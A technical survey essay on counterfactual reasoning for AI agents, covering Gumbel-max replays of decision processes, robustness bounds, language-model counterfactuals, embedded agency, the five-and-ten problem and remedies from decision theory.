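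These probabilities are enough for planning ahead, but a replay requires an equation sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ), where uₜ is the hidden disturbance at step t. The agent works out which disturbances could have produced each observed transition. Then it goes back to the first state and follows the new policy, applying at each step the disturbance it inferred for that step. Since it can rarely infer a disturbance exactly, it gets a new set of transition probabilities for each step, which it can use to evaluate any policy.

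### Sampling with reusable noise

The agent still needs a function f. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed one that works for any finite list of outcomes:

1. Take the logarithm of each outcome's probability.
2. Add a random number to each, drawn separately from the Gumbel distribution. (A computer can do this by drawing u evenly between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log u).)
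3. Choose the outcome with the largest total.

This procedure selects each outcome with exactly its assigned probability. All the randomness is in the added numbers, which don't depend on the action, so the agent can keep them while it changes the probabilities.

The robot's grip a lifts 40% of parts, and its grip a′ lifts 70%. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for success and 0.5 for failure. With grip a, the totals are log 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.72 for success and log 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.01 for failure, so the robot drops the part. With grip a′, the same noise gives −0.16 for success and −0.70 for failure, so the robot would have lifted it. If the noise for failure had been 1.5, both grips would have failed.

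The robot can't observe the noise, but it can draw many pairs of numbers and discard those with which grip a would have succeeded. It then applies the remaining pairs to grip a′. Grip a′ succeeds with half of them, so the robot's answer is 50%.

The trials are consistent with any answer from 50% to 100%. The Gumbel-max model gives the lowest, 50%, because it satisfies a condition that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the actual action and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If i occurred, the alternative can lead to a different outcome j only if p′ⱼ/pⱼ is greater than p′ᵢ/pᵢ. This is because the noise is fixed, so j can overtake i only if j's log-probability rises by more than i's.

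Switching from grip a to grip a′ multiplies the chance of success by 1.75 and the chance of failure by 0.5. Under the stability condition, a part that grip a lifts would therefore never fall from grip a′. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies the monotonicity assumption of the previous section, which gives exactly 50%.

They introduced the condition to exclude some odd answers that arise with more than two outcomes. Suppose a program divides the line from 0 to 1 into four segments, one per outcome, and picks the outcome in whose segment a random point falls. Under the actual action the segments have lengths 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and under the alternative they are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If outcome 2 occurred, the point lay between 0.25 and 0.5, so the alternative would have led to outcome 3. Yet the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and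 leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. If the program lists the last two outcomes in the opposite order, the answer is outcome 4 instead.

### Looking for faults in a treatment policy

Oberst and Sontag tried their method on a simulator of sepsis patients. They generated 1,000 patient records with a policy close to the best possible, then deleted glucose levels and diabetes status from the records. They learned a decision process and a new treatment policy from the remaining data. The new policy was worse than the original one, but its estimated reward was higher under two standard estimation methods.

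The average reward over the replays was just as misleading, because averaging the replays over all the paths that could have been observed gives the same model's ordinary prediction. The individual replays were useful. In 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had learned that patients usually go home if their other three vital signs are normal and treatment stops. A doctor with access to the full chart could spot the mistake.

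A replay can pick out the cases where an expert is most likely to notice that the world model is false, but it doesn't correct the model.

### Bounds instead of a single causal model

No data can show that the Gumbel-max model is the right one, as its inventors acknowledge. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) object that an explanation based on it may therefore be wrong. They also give an example in which its result looks arbitrary. A system moves from state 0 to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and from state 1 to states 0 and 2 with probabilities of 40% and 60%. It was in state 0 and moved to state 1. The question is where it would have gone if it had been in state 1 instead. From state 0, states 0 and 2 were equally likely and neither occurred, so the observation gives no reason to favour either.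 But the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of state 2 from 60% to 65%.

Their alternative is to compute the range of answers over all the causal models that fit the decision process. Let p be the probability of the transition that occurred, and q the ordinary probability of the outcome in question under the alternative. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

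max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, q/p).

For the dropped part, p is 0.6 and q is 0.7, so the range is again 50% to 100%. In the three-state example, the range for state 2 is 0% to 100%. Ranges this wide compound with each step, and after a long path they exclude almost nothing.

Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the replay than in an ordinary prediction, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely. (The earlier monotonicity assumption instead compares two actions.) With both assumptions, the answer for state 2 is exactly 60%, and the range for the dropped part shrinks to between 50% and 70%. They get a range rather than exactly 50% because they apply stability only to the transition that occurred, while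 the derivation of 50% also applies it to parts that grip a would have lifted.

Searching over causal models directly is impractical because each value of the disturbance specifies a next state for every combination of state and action. With ten states and four actions, there are 10⁴⁰ possible values. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds as this search would. In their tests, computing the bounds with these formulas was between 4 and 251 times as fast as sampling Gumbel noise.

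An agent can use the bounds to choose the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case. The researchers compared such policies with Gumbel-max policies on 100 observed paths in each of five simulated environments. The bounds-based policies had the higher worst-case reward in all five, for example 1,660 against −85 in the sepsis simulator and 37 against 3 in a small navigation task. This is expected, since only the bounds-based method tries to maximize the worst case. The size of the gap matters more because it shows how much a replay can depend on an untestable assumption. In a grid world where the bounds were close together (0.08 apart on average), the two methods chose nearly identical policies for two of the three paths examined in detail.

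The cautious policy can also miss possible improvements. When moves in the grid world often went in an unintended direction, it stayed on the observed path unless it could guarantee an improvement. For one sepsis patient who died, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the cautious one, although neither reliably improved the outcome.

All this assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), replaces them with confidence intervals estimated from recorded runs. The method then looks for the fewest action changes that would have achieved a given expected reward under every causal model and every set of probabilities within the intervals. The Gumbel-max model often underestimates how many changes are needed.

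In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing a single action avoided the fire on most replayed paths by sending the robot back towards the start, but none of these paths reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% of paths reached the goal. How much the agent would have had to do differently thus depends on which better outcome the user has in mind.

### When the observed path stops mattering

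A replay can also stop depending on the case it is meant to replay. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in the Gumbel-max model. The model has one noise value for each state that the system might enter next, and an observed transition gives information only about the values for states that were possible at that point. If the replay reaches a state from which none of those states can come next, the inferred noise is no better than fresh noise, and the counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary P(s′ | s, a). An agent that appears to be replaying one patient's illness is then predicting what would happen to any patient in that state.

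This kind of empty answer is hard to notice because the replay still produces plausible paths, but the agent can test for it without sampling any noise. Kazemi and colleagues define the observed path as having one-step influence on a state-action pair at time t if that pair shares at least one possible next state with the observed pair at time t.

An agent that requires one-step influence throughout may be unable to depart from the observed path. The researchers therefore define a weaker condition, k-step influence, which holds if some path of k steps from the state and action reaches a point where there is one-step influence. They also count it as satisfied when fewer than k steps of the record remain. A larger k weakens the restriction, and once k exceeds the length of the path, there is no restriction.

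Their algorithm removes the parts of the replay that violate the condition:

1. For each step of the observed path, collect all the states that could have come next.
2. Search backwards from these states to find every state that can lead to one of them within k steps.
3. Keep the transitions between the states found, and all transitions in the last k steps.
4. Delete unreachable states, dead ends, and any action that has some chance of leading outside what remains.
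5. Find the policy with the highest expected reward that changes at most m of the observed actions.

In a 4 × 4 grid world, the observed path entered a dangerous square at time 3. When k was 6 or less, no permitted policy did better, because every influenced path led back to that square. When k was 7, the agent could reach the goal and get the highest possible value. In the sepsis simulator, a large k was also needed to improve much on a path that ended in death. For a patient who was still ill at the end, k = 3 was enough for the best result.

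The trade-off between reward and influence was clearest in an epidemic model. It began with one infected person among ten, and the observed policy did nothing for seven steps. Expected reward rose steadily as the researchers allowed a larger k and more changed actions. With no influence restriction, the best policy was to vaccinate the infected person at once, which in this model removes that person from the population and ends the epidemic. The restriction also reduced computation, leaving 210 of 19,355 states at k = 7.

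The epidemic example makes me doubt that an agent should always impose the restriction. The obvious lesson of that run is to vaccinate the only infected person. This works whatever the hidden disturbances were, so evidence about them could not have improved the answer. An agent that excludes such policies may withhold its best advice. It would do better to give the advice and mark the steps where the prediction no longer uses the observed case. The restriction makes more sense when the user wants to know about a particular patient and the outcome depends heavily on chance.

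The loss of influence also depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. Suppose a gust has a 10% chance of blowing a robot one square east, wherever it is in a yard. In the actual run, a gust blew the robot east at step 5. In the replay, the robot is at the other end of the yard at that step, and the two positions share no possible next squares. If the designer describes each outcome as the robot's next square, the Gumbel-max model gives a 10% chance of a gust in the replay, the same as without the observation, and the bounds of Lally and colleagues run from 0 to 100%. If the designer describes the outcomes as "moved as commanded" and "blown east", both positions have the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and the Gumbel-max model gives a 100% chance that a gust would have blown the robot east.

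The right description depends on whether one gust covers the whole yard. The designer has to know this, just as McCarthy's agent has to know whether a box has a fixed length. The model also draws separate noise for each step, so a lasting cause, such as diabetes in the sepsis simulator, has to be part of the state. Otherwise, evidence of it at one step has no effect on the next.

### Replaying the choices of a language model

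An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, such as a command or the number of an option. The model generates this text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It scores every possible next token and draws one at random, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to be drawn. Ivi Chatzi and colleagues, and Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, have applied the Gumbel-max model to these draws. Their methods infer the noise behind each token, change the prompt or the model, and generate the text again with the same noise.

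This replay always favours the tokens that occurred the first time. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that it can therefore preserve the wording of an action but lose its meaning. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise makes option 2 more likely, so the replay turns a cautious agent into a reckless one. If the jungle scene has a fourth option, the noise for it is undefined, because the bear scene had only three.

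They propose replaying a description of what the action meant. The designer chooses a variable Y, such as whether the action is cautious, whose value depends on both the action and the situation. The method then has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden disturbance behind the observed value of Y, without inferring the noise behind the tokens.
2. Use this disturbance to find the distribution of Y in the new situation.
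3. Adjust the language model's ordinary probabilities for actions in the new situation to match that distribution.

Suppose the language model would choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the second step shows that the agent would certainly have been cautious, the third step removes option 2 and rescales the others to 40% and 60%. The method needs only samples of the language model's output, so it also works with models whose internals are inaccessible.

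Pona and colleagues tested it on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards. They altered the model so that it wrote about women instead of men, and asked how 250 biographies would have continued. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases when they reused the token noise and in 4% when they used profession as Y. The intended change of gender was about as strong either way. In a similar test with emotions in Reddit comments, the rate of change fell from 32% to 2% with GPT-2 XL and from 37% to 5% with Llama 3.2 1B.

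These figures show that the method holds Y steady, as designed, but not that Y was the right thing to hold steady. When another language model chose the categories for the Reddit comments, the rates were much higher, at 27% and 41%, though still below those for token noise. An agent that hides from bears may not be cautious about lions, but a designer who uses "cautious" as Y assumes that whatever made the agent hide from the bear would also have affected its choice in the jungle. The sensible precaution is to repeat the query with another reasonable choice of Y and see whether the answer changes.

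### Do language models infer the hidden value?

A language model can also answer counterfactual queries directly, by reasoning in words. To do this properly, it has to infer the hidden disturbance from what happened, which is the abduction step. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that many tests of counterfactual reasoning state all the relevant facts. A model can then skip abduction and answer by changing one input and solving the problem again.

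Their own test uses short computer programs. The researchers give the language model the program, an input x and the output, but not a second input r. The model must give the output that a different x would have produced with the same r. For example, suppose the program returns the remainder when x × r is divided by 6, where r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If the output was 4 with x = 2, r must be 2, 5 or 8. With x = 3, the output would have been 0 or 3, and a complete answer includes both. For comparison, they also ask the same questions with r revealed.

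With r revealed, reasoning models such as o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, were nearly perfect on the programs. With r hidden, the accuracy of o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet fell by 25–40%. Here are some of the shares of questions with a hidden r that models answered completely:

| Model | If-else programs | Programs with while loops | Programs with three hidden inputs |
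|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 4% | 42% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 47% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 74% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 3% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on worked solutions | 59% | 2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 68% | 8% | 36% |

The tests date from October 2025, and newer models may do much better. Some of the gap also reflects the extra computation rather than a failure to understand the question. With r hidden, the model may have to run the program for many values of r, so it has more chances to make a mistake. A fairer comparison would list the possible values and ask for the output with each. Trying every value of r is a correct way to perform abduction if the model keeps only the values that reproduce the observed output, and it fails only when there are too many values to try. Vashishtha and colleagues nevertheless count it as a typical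 failure. They also found a more serious fault, which is that some models assumed a value such as r = 3 when the problem looked too hard. These models then gave a definite answer about a case that may not be the actual one. A user can detect this by asking the model to run the original input with its assumed r and checking whether it gets the observed output.

The last two rows of the table compare two ways of training the same small model, both using only if-else programs. Imitating a stronger model's worked solutions helped greatly with if-else programs but not with while loops. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct answers, also improved results on the other kinds of program and on word problems in plain English. According to ratings by o4-mini, the models trained this way usually followed the right steps, and many of their remaining errors were in calculation.

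## Why an agent that can predict its own choice misjudges the alternatives

In a structural causal model, an agent can treat its own choice as a separate variable that it sets from outside. But a robot's choice is computed by a machine, which is part of the building just like the lift. If the world model includes that machine, the agent may know its choice before it acts, and every other option then contradicts what it knows.

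*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the change with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which for him is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can ask what each button would do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She takes exactly one action in that world and has no function with an input for her choice.

### An action of probability zero

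A common way to evaluate an action A is to calculate how likely each outcome B is, given that the agent takes A. This probability is P(A and B)/P(A). Suppose a delivery robot knows that it will turn right at a junction. The probability that it turns left is 0, and so is the probability that it turns left and arrives on time. Its chance of arriving on time, given that it turns left, is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. As a result, the robot can't compare the left turn with the right one.

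Under standard probability theory, an agent that knows its own source code also knows what it will choose, because every logical truth has a probability of 1 and what a program returns for a given input is a logical truth. Real agents can't work out every consequence of what they know, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that they may still face the same problem.

An agent that is slightly unsure of its choice avoids the division by zero, but its estimate for the alternative can still be misleading. In a version of Demski and Garrabrant's example, the robot turns left only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens at one junction in a million. Nine out of ten damaged robots crash, so the probability of a crash given a left turn is 90%, although the left corridor is perfectly safe for a working robot. The figure is correct for damaged robots, but the robot's decision should depend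 on what would happen if it turned left with its circuits intact. If working robots always turn right because of this estimate, only damaged robots ever turn left, and the estimate stays at 90%.

An intervention would give the right answer, because it separates the turn from the cosmic ray. But to intervene, the agent needs a model in which its choice is already a separate variable. Demski and Garrabrant argue that people who write down decision problems make this separation from outside, by describing a world with a gap where an agent goes. An agent inside the world can't observe how outcomes depend on its choice, because it makes only one.

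### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof gets a definite answer about the action it doesn't take, but the answer can be wrong. Suppose an agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its universe by two short programs, here slightly reworded:

```
A:  Search for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),
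    where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
    If the search finds one with x > y, return 5.
    Otherwise, return 10.
```

U:  If A = 5, return 5.
    If A = 10, return 10.
```

A stands for the bill the agent takes and U for the money it gets. Each program can refer to its own code and the other's. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, even though one would expect the search to find nothing in favour of the five and the agent to take the ten by default.

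The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof" in the agent's proof system. Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then it can prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains why this is surprising. The Riemann hypothesis is a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. The claim that it is true if it is provable seems harmless, but if the system could prove that claim, it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

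The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself and some basic conditions on provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists. One condition is that if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable, and so is "S is provable". Together they give a proof of P.
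3. By assumption, the system can prove that a proof of P implies P. So it can prove "if S is provable, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and with step 3 this gives P.

To apply the theorem to the two bills, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds it. Since P has x = 5 and y = 0, the agent returns 5.
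3. The universe then returns 5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is also true, because a material conditional with a false antecedent always is.
5. Both halves of P are therefore true. Steps 1 to 4 have shown that □P → P.
6. These steps use only the two programs and elementary reasoning, so the proof system can carry them out itself. This gives □(□P → P).
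7. By Löb's theorem, □P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent takes the five because it can prove that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and a bad evaluation of this kind is a spurious counterfactual. The proof makes the conditional true because the agent acts on it, whereas proving the Riemann hypothesis would not make the hypothesis true.

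The opposite consequent is also provable. "A = 10 → U = 10" follows in one line from the universe's program, so taking the ten would yield both 0 and 10, which exposes the fault. This agent never compares the two conclusions, because it acts as soon as it has a proof with x > y.

### What the derivation needs

Step 2 assumes that if P has a proof, the agent finds it. A real program stops searching at some limit, such as after checking all proofs of up to k characters. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length that covers this case. Let P(k) be the sentence P for an agent with search limit k. The system can prove, for every k, that if P(k) has a proof within the limit, then P(k) is true. Critch's theorem then implies that the system proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. P(k) can be true only if the agent takes the five, because taking the ten yields 10,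 not 0. So an agent with a high enough search limit takes the five, while one with a low limit may find no proof and take the ten by default.

Critch's own example shows that a self-fulfilling proof can also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise betrays. By the bounded theorem, two copies of FairBot cooperate if their search limits are large enough, even though it seems that each would wait for the other until its search ran out. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out the outcome without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

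The agent with the two bills also treats its options unequally. It takes the five if it finds a proof, and the ten only if it finds none. If the designer swaps these roles, the agent takes the ten. An agent without a default could act on the first proof it finds that compares the options, but its choice would then depend on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten here, because it can prove from the programs in a few lines that each bill yields its own value.

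*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that starting with short proofs isn't safe in general. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a proposed theory of rational choice.) Suppose the universe carries out a long computation before it pays out the 10. A non-spurious proof in favour of the 10 becomes longer because it has to follow this computation. The spurious proof stays about as short as before because it can leave out the part of the program that the agent never reaches. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof, so a good result doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

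That post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Its main example separates the agent from its proof searcher. The agent acts on any valid proof that some action is best. The searcher looks only for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. A comment on *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher* attributes the danger to the searcher ignoring natural proofs and the agent obeying whatever the searcher finds. So checking every proof for validity doesn't protect an agent from whoever controls the search.

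Finally, the proof system must contain the agent's own program. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* notes that without the program, the step from □P ("P is provable") to P fails. But removing the program would again leave the agent outside the world it reasons about.

Further thought does not correct the mistake, because a longer search produces the spurious proof. Once the agent has acted on that proof, P is true, so no later discovery can refute it. Being unsure about the situation often doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% certain of facing the five-and-ten problem can still have the same trouble when it reasons about that 95% case.

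### Estimates that nobody tests

An agent can get stuck in a similar way without proving anything or knowing its own code. Suppose a delivery robot tries each of two corridors once. The left one normally takes two minutes, but that day spilled paint makes the trip take ten. The right one takes three. From then on the robot always turns right, so it never corrects its ten-minute estimate for the left corridor.

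The robot corrects an estimate that is too favourable by acting on it and seeing the result, but it avoids actions it rates too low, so it doesn't collect the evidence that would correct those estimates. The errors left after long experience therefore tend to make untried actions look worse than they are. The robot can't detect these errors from its daily trips, but it can notice the risk by storing how many trials support each estimate and how old those trials are.

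An estimate can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong later choices. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call this predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. It affects agents built from a predictive model that learns from records of many players and then picks the moves it predicts a winning player would make.

Their example is a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, players who start with hearts win half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with diamonds win only a quarter of their games, because most of them choose hearts later. Two thirds of all winners therefore started with hearts, and the model starts with hearts two thirds of the time. It chooses its first move as if a random player would make the rest,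 but if it started with diamonds, it would choose diamonds twice more and win.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games removes this error in the limit, as long as the model initially gives every move a nonzero probability. In the card game, the share of games that start with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the proof covers only the limit.

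### Taking one's own action as evidence

An agent that doesn't know its choice in advance can still draw false conclusions from it afterwards. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and explain it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of what the expert did and found, but the records don't show what the expert knew.

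As a predictor, the model works perfectly. It expects the expert to open each box half the time, and once the expert has opened box 1, it rightly infers that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × ½)/(1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Now the model acts in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as another observation, it makes the same calculation and becomes certain that it will get the prize. It would have been just as certain after picking box 2.

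The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice does not. The model should therefore treat its choice as an intervention, which leaves its beliefs about the boxes as they were:

P(prize | do(open 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The error also makes the model misjudge the alternative. Whichever box it picks, it concludes that the other box would have contained the frog, so it always evaluates its own choice as the right one until it looks inside.

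In the two-box problem, opening the box reveals the truth, but in a longer task the delusion can persist despite the evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitating model isn't told which arm is best, so at first it assigns each a probability of 20%.

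Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Compared with each other arm, the loss makes arm 3 a third as likely to be the best. But if the model also counts its own pull as evidence, the pull makes arm 3 six times as likely, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. Together these effects double the odds in favour of arm 3 and raise its probability from 20% to 33%, so a deluded model becomes more confident in an arm every time it pulls it and loses. If the model had treated the pull as an intervention, the probability would have fallen to 8%.

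Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. When the model treated its pulls as observations, two of the three runs settled mostly on a wrong arm. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs settled mostly on the best arm. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the pattern.

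A language model's actions are the words it writes. If a model lacks information about who wrote a research paper, it may guess "Maxwell". In the human texts it was trained on, people who named an author usually knew who it was. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the model may then treat its own guess as coming from someone who knew, and build on it in the rest of its answer.

Avoiding the error requires knowing what caused what. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the model would be right to infer the prize's location from its choice. Ortega and colleagues also give conditions under which the error hardly matters. If the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, its own actions add little false evidence.

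One proposed solution is to train the model with an expert who watches it act and names the action they would have taken at each point. In general, recordings of the expert acting are not enough on their own, however many there are, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes.

Douglas and colleagues instead retrained a model on its own attempts, labelled by whether they succeeded. The task was to open a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the recorded experts knew them. After training on expert games, the model was far too confident that its own moves would open the lock. Retraining reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time, against 16%), so the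 retraining mainly corrected its overconfidence.

### AIXI inside its own world

AIXI is an idealized learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers an enormous class of possible environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. AIXI is outside its environment, like the player of a video game, and its hypotheses are only about its percepts (its observations and rewards).

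Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to include an agent's own actions in its model. Their joint AIXI uses a single model for the whole history of actions and percepts, as if the same rules produced both. A hypothesis then gains weight for predicting the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, which is the same false evidence that misled the gambler with five arms.

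Their negative result concerns a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint model fails to learn this rule. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI it never drops below a fixed positive value.

The joint model's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, partly to allow for histories that stop. A small change, rescaling them to add up to 1, lets the model learn to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

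Both theorems allow for the worst possible actions, as if an opponent had chosen them. They do so because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so no hypothesis is guaranteed to describe them. But the sequences on which the joint model fails are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one, so we don't know whether it would behave well when it chooses its own actions. The theorems also cover only predictions of what follows the action taken, so they don't show how well the agent would judge the alternatives.

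Wyeth and Hutter prefer an earlier variant, reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses can use an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. The hypotheses can then describe the agent's own behaviour, but the theory still assumes unlimited computing power.

### Do real planners have these problems?

One objection is that real planners never prove anything about themselves. A chess program tries each legal move in its model of the game and compares the results. The model doesn't include the program, so no move contradicts anything in the model. People choosing between five and ten dollars also take the ten without difficulty.

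Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this, and they do not expect future machines to get into trouble by inferring their own actions. They use the five-and-ten problem to show that nobody can yet state what makes a prediction about an untaken action reasonable, even when the agent knows everything about a very simple world. A person who is sure to take the ten might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five". This prediction is absurd but harmless, because she still takes the better bill. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about the better bill and be unable to recover.

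Of these problems, the spurious proof gives the least reason to worry about present planners. As Critch notes, anyone can already give a theorem prover a copy of its own code and ask for proofs about it. But the problem also requires an agent that will act on a proof about what it will do, and *pitfalls with proofs* treats this willingness as what makes the agent vulnerable. A designer could create such an agent by letting it verify its own plans with such a prover, so the result is best read as a constraint on that design.

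Any planner that estimates results from records of its own behaviour can end up dividing by zero, because an action it never takes has a frequency of zero. A neural network will extrapolate instead of reporting an error, as did the model trained on data from an autopilot that never made sharp turns.

The objection does not apply to the robot that avoids the left corridor, because that robot needs only a habit of choosing whatever looks best, not a model of itself.

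Self-delusion also remains possible, because it only requires a model that learned from people who knew more than it does. Douglas and colleagues demonstrated it in a small trained network, but it is less certain whether it causes many of the errors large language models make. Ortega and colleagues base their argument for this on theory and an invented conversation. Most assistants are also trained further on their own outputs, which should reduce the effect. It is most likely to persist where the model could not learn from that training whether a guess was right.

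## Keeping the alternatives open: remedies and their costs

An agent that knows which action it will take can't suppose that it takes a different one without contradicting what it knows. Most remedies avoid this contradiction by keeping every action possible, in some sense, until the agent has compared them all. They differ in how they do this and in the new mistakes they cause.

### Cutting the choice from its causes

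The most common remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, which cuts the link between the agent's program and its action. No option can then contradict what the agent knows about its own program.

One problem with this, which Soares and Fallenstein raise in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, is that an accurate model of a robot contains transistors, not a variable called "action". If the robot's program runs on several machines, it may also be unclear where to cut.

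The other problem arises when the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An intervention on one copy's action leaves the other's unchanged. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, then cooperating is worth 2p, and betraying is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Betraying looks better by 1 whatever p is, so both copies betray and get 1 each. But identical programs can't act differently, so the only possible results were 2 each or 1 each.

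Many decision theorists still consider betrayal rational, because neither player's choice affects the other's. Soares and Fallenstein disagree with them about what to keep fixed when supposing that one copy cooperates. Defenders of betrayal keep the other copy's action fixed, while their opponents keep fixed the fact that the two programs are the same.

This matters even when the copy is imperfect. If the opponent's action matches the agent's 80% of the time, agents that cooperate get 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and agents that betray get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperators do better whenever the actions match more than 75% of the time.

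A natural repair is to intervene on the program's output instead of the physical action, so that the change reaches every copy of the program. The agent then needs a model of logical connections as well as causal ones, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to build one. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language, and work out how a change in its own output affects programs that only resemble it.

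Another proposal intervenes on the agent's code. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can ask what the universe would return if a substitute program that always takes the ten ran in its place. The substitute's output is obvious, so a spurious proof can't arise, and the agent takes the ten. But this intervention can still fail when others read the agent's code. Suppose the other player cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on that player's cooperation. A substitute that always cooperates doesn't meet this condition, so the agent expects betrayal whatever it does, and it betrays too.

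### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can instead leave the choice connected to its causes and use it as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent.

If such an agent is sure that its opponent runs the same program, it expects the opponent to make the same choice it does. Cooperating is then worth 2 and betraying 1, so the agent cooperates. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

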